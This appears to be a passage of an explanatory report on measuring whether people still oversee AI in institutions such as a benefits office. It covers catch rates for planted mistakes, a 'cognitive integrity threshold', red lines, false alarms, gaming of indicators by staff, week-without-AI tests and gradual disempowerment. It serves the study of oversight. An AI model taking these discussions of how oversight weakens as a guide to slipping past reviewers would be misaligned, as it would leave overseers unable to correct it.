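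Sahm chose her threshold by studying past recessions. A threshold for human influence can't be checked against past cases, because there are no confirmed cases of institutions slowly losing control to AI. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on automation, but neither has proposed a value at which it would slow down.

### Level, trend and gap

A warning can come from a level (the reading on a given date), a trend (how the reading changes over time) or a gap between two measures that should move together. The numbers below are for a hypothetical office where 5% of the AI's recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch the same share of real mistakes as of planted ones.

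| Half-year | AI recommendations a month | Share of mistakes caught | Mistakes that get through each month | Growth in AI output since the start | Growth in effective review since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 80% | 100 | | |
| 2 | 12,000 | 76% | 144 | 20% | 14% |
| 3 | 14,000 | 71% | 203 | 40% | 24% |
| 4 | 17,000 | 66% | 289 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 20,000 | 60% | 400 | 100% | 50% |

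The number of mistakes that get through is:

uncaught mistakes = recommendations × AI error rate × (1 − share caught)

Delegation doubles, and so does the share of mistakes that reviewers miss, from 20% to 40%. Uncaught mistakes therefore quadruple, from 100 to 400 a month. Reviewers also correct more mistakes, 600 a month instead of 400, which a manager could present as an improvement.

"Effective review" in the table is the number of recommendations multiplied by the share of mistakes caught. A level rule (catch rate below 65%) would require a response only in the fifth half-year. A trend rule (two falls in a row) and a gap rule (AI output growing at least 10 percentage points more than effective review) would both require one in the third, a year earlier.

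Few organisations could calculate the gap today. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that developers of AI agents largely measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight separately.

A widening gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it also doesn't prove that control is inadequate, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out. Safeguards may still be more than adequate while the gap grows, and a gap that stays the same may have been unsafe all along.

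More uncaught AI mistakes also don't always mean more wrong decisions. Suppose caseworkers used to decide the extra 10,000 cases alone and got 3% of them wrong. Automating those cases removes 300 human mistakes a month and adds 300 uncaught AI mistakes, so applicants as a group are no worse off. If the caseworkers got only 1% wrong, automation removes only 100 human mistakes, and the monthly total of wrong decisions doubles from 200 to 400.

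A better AI system could hide the reviewers' decline. If its error rate fell to 1.25%, only 100 mistakes a month would get through in the last half-year, the same as at the start. But if an update later raised the error rate back to 5%, 400 a month would get through. The office should therefore track the catch rate even when very few decisions turn out wrong.

### The cognitive integrity threshold

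In *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a "cognitive integrity threshold", the least that someone in a given role must understand about a task to oversee AI meaningfully. Below it is "empty oversight", where a person still approves each result but couldn't work out what had gone wrong or how to fix it.

In their account, people overseeing an AI system must be able to verify a result, reconstruct the reasoning behind it, and recognise when a case is beyond what the system can handle. They don't need to be able to do the whole job by hand. A doctor who works with AI, for example, should still be able to list the plausible diagnoses, spot contradictions and recognise when to call for help.

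Loss of skill differs from automation bias, which concerns how people behave when they get advice. A caseworker who accepts AI recommendations too readily may still be able to decide a claim alone, while one who distrusts the AI may no longer know enough to correct it.

Lin and colleagues want each institution to write down what its overseers must understand, how to test this without AI's help, and what failure would look like. For disability claims, overseers might need to understand the income rules and why two similar illnesses can lead to different awards. The test might be to work through ten files without summaries. It would be a sign of failure if staff who noticed an odd result could only ask the AI to explain it.

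If people fall below the threshold, the institution can redesign how they work with the AI, change the human role (for example by adding a second reviewer), or give the responsibility to someone able to fulfill it. The paper also argues that blame should fall on those who were able to intervene. If managers set a pace that leaves no time to check files, they should answer for the mistakes, even if an official signed off on the files.

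The paper offers no new data and no number for how much understanding is enough. A single number for every job would make little sense, because the answer depends on the person, the subject and the purpose, as *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues. The claim that oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of declining steadily is more doubtful.

An office could test this by comparing caseworkers' scores on unaided files with the share of planted mistakes they catch. Suppose everyone who scores above 60 catches about 80% of the mistakes, and everyone below 60 catches about 20%. Because the catch rate drops sharply at 60, the office could set its threshold safely above that score. If the catch rate instead falls a little with each lost point, any threshold is a policy choice, like the pass mark in a driving test, and could still be useful, though someone would have to justify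 it.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. The interviewers asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from AI developers or governments if crossed. The researchers were split on whether red lines for automated AI research were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems.

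One problem was how precisely to specify a red line. One participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. The cognitive integrity threshold has the same problem. Requiring staff to understand the system expresses the concern, but understanding is hard to measure. A score of 80% on a forty-question test is easy to measure, but staff could reach it by memorizing the answers without understanding the system.

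Participants also doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. They worried too that a line might be drawn so early that it blocked useful work, or too late to help. If Anthropic had promised in 2024 to stop once AI wrote half its code, it would have crossed that line long ago, with people there still making the main decisions.

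Almost all participants favoured transparency, such as compulsory reporting on how far AI research has been automated. But transparency doesn't ensure that anyone acts. Australian officials continued Robodebt for years despite having legal advice, test results and tribunal rulings against it.

A workable compromise would be to require a modest response whenever a reading crosses a fixed threshold. For example, if reviewers miss more than 25% of planted mistakes, the office would have to investigate within a month and publish its answer. One participant called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fairly crude but trustworthy threshold would be enough here, because crossing it by accident would do little harm.

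The survey is limited evidence here because its sample wasn't random and its questions concerned AI research, where a red line might halt a company's most valuable work. An audit office could enforce a limit on a benefits office much more easily than a government could enforce one on every AI laboratory in the world.

### False alarms and late alarms

The Sahm rule signalled a recession in the summer of 2024, but the US economy kept growing that year. Rules for monitoring AI would also raise false alarms, and simple trend rules would raise many. If nothing has really changed at an office, three readings taken there can come in any of six orders by chance, and one of those is a steady decline. A rule that reacts to two falls in a row would therefore give a false alarm at about 17 in 100 such offices.

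Adding indicators makes false alarms more likely. If each of ten independent indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Across 100 healthy offices with ten indicators each, a regulator would expect about 50 false alarms. Repeating each test that raised an alarm would cut these to two or three. But if a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real decline, requiring two positive results lowers that chance to 64%.

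How sure an office should be before it acts depends on what the action costs. Suppose reviewers at an office may have stopped catching serious mistakes, which would cost applicants €1 million, and that any of these responses would prevent the loss:

| Response | Cost | Worth doing if the chance of a real problem is above |
|---|---|---|
| Give reviewers fewer cases for a month | €20,000 | 2% |
| Add a second reviewer for every refusal | €100,000 | 10% |
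| Suspend the AI system | €500,000 | 50% |

The last column is the cost of the response divided by the loss it would prevent. A reading that suggests a 15% chance of a real problem would justify a second reviewer but not a suspension. An institution therefore needs several thresholds, each tied to a response, and it should start with the cheap responses.

Other indicators give a true warning too late. If the office in the first table learned of mistakes only from appeals that took a year, then by the time it discovered that 203 a month were getting through, the number would already have reached 400. Labour's share of tax revenue could fall even later, after employers had stopped needing many of their workers. Changes in what an AI system may do alone, or in the number of staff who can decide a case unaided, come earlier, though they are weaker evidence of harm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead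 Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that long-term studies or methods like time-series forecasting might infer disempowerment before the worst effects occur. Forecasting methods would still need examples to learn from.

### When the number becomes the goal

People change their behaviour once a number has consequences, as the insurer's reviewers did when managers made a 5% override rate the target. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) described ambulance services in England whose recorded response times bunched just below the official target of eight minutes. Some of those ambulances had probably arrived later than the records showed.

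A benefits office with a limit on missed mistakes could stay under it by asking for easier planted mistakes, running the tests in quiet weeks or sending the test files to its best reviewers. Its reviewers could also reject almost everything.

Lin and colleagues expect a subtler kind of gaming, which they call ritualisation. If software asks officials to explain their reasoning before it shows the AI's answer, busy officials will soon paste in the same sentence every time. They regard this as a rational response to an employer who rewards speed. They suggest giving employees credit for time spent reconstructing decisions and for escalating cases. But staff could game those measures too, by working slowly or escalating easy cases.

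Any indicator can be gamed, but some precautions make this harder. An outside auditor can write the planted mistakes and choose when to send them. The office can report wrongful rejections next to missed mistakes, so that readers can see when staff improve one figure by worsening the other. The auditor can also measure a few things that carry no penalty. If the official catch rate rises from 70% to 90% while the share of wrong decisions in a random sample stays the same, staff have probably learned to pass the test.

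Keeping the threshold secret would also help, but then people outside the office couldn't tell whether the office had crossed it. It is better to publish the threshold and keep the test files secret.

### What a single score hides

A government might want to combine all these measures into one score and act when the score drops too low. To do so it has to choose weights, and the weights can decide the result. Suppose two offices have these invented scores out of 100:

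| | Staff control of the AI | Applicants' power to correct mistakes | Score with weights of 70% and 30% | Score with weights of 30% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 90 | 40 | 75 | 55 |
| Office B | 60 | 80 | 66 | 74 |

Office A ranks above office B if staff control gets more weight than applicants' power, and below it if the weights are reversed. Statistics can't settle which weights are right, because they depend on whose influence matters most. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes this problem in its own measure of human agency, a number from 0 to 1 that doesn't show how influence is shared among people or which decisions they can still contest.

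If staff control counts for 70% of the score and applicants' ability to correct errors counts for 30%, an office with perfect staff control and no way for applicants to correct anything would score 70, ahead of office B. A government can avoid this by setting a minimum for each component.

Missing data cause similar problems. Bodkin and colleagues describe a fictional team whose software combines three measures to rank AI models. When a test run stops early, the software fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run can outrank a finished one. The team's leader thinks the software excludes unfinished runs. If an index of public offices filled gaps the same way, an office would get a better score by refusing to measure its worst service.

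### A week without AI

Reversibility is a more practical test than a combined score. An institution can switch off its AI for a week and see whether its staff can do the work.

Other sectors already prepare to work without their usual systems. British regulators require banks to set a limit on how much disruption to each important service is tolerable, and to show they could stay within it in a severe but plausible crisis. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation could weaken their ability to recover from trouble. Ireland's health service had an unplanned test in May 2021, when a ransomware attack forced it to shut down its computers. Staff went back to paper, and full recovery took about four months.

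The banks' approach offers a way to choose a threshold without waiting for a disaster. In the invented trial week, the benefits office decided 310 cases without AI instead of the usual 1,150. Suppose only 230 of the weekly cases are urgent, because the applicants have no other income. The threshold would then be 230 cases a week, and the office could decide 80 more than that without AI. If it managed 260 cases next year and 210 the year after, it would fall below the threshold in the second year, and the drop to 260 would give it a year's warning.

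An office could pass a test of working without AI by cancelling leave and working overtime, which it couldn't keep up for three months. It might also pass only because its "manual" process used forms that the AI had already filled in, and that process couldn't serve as a fallback if the AI failed.

Staff who can keep the payments going may still be unable to change what the office does. Chin and colleagues describe humanity's control as the collective capacity to "set and reset goals", and the same idea applies to a single office. A ministry could test this by inventing a new policy, such as putting people at risk of eviction first, and asking staff to apply it in a separate copy of the system. It would record who was allowed to make the change, how long it took and whether the right people moved up the queue. Staff might lack the authority because the contract reserves such changes for the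 supplier, or they might have it but be unable to tell whether the new instructions had worked.

### Temporary delegation and permanent loss

An office that fails these tests depends on its AI system but may still be able to recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that neither dependence nor temporary delegation is permanent disempowerment. Even failing to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that the loss is permanent. Anyone who claims it is has to explain why people couldn't retrain, hire, change suppliers or rewrite the rules.

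Institutions sometimes recover skills they have given up. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because of concern about relying on satellites. Books and experienced navigators were still available, so the Academy didn't have to rediscover the method.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that once an institution's human capacity drops below a critical level, the institution can become unable to afford to rebuild it, because rebuilding competes for money with AI systems that already do the work. In the paper's simulation, institutions reach that point after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. Those figures depend on assumptions about an imagined future, so they are a poor basis for a timetable.

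An office can use its staff records to calculate a more useful date, the latest it can start training replacements. Suppose the last person who can teach newcomers to decide claims unaided retires in three years, and training takes two. The office has one year to start, even if it has just passed its week without AI. If it misses that date, it could still borrow teachers from another office, unless every other office bought the same system at about the same time and let its teachers go.
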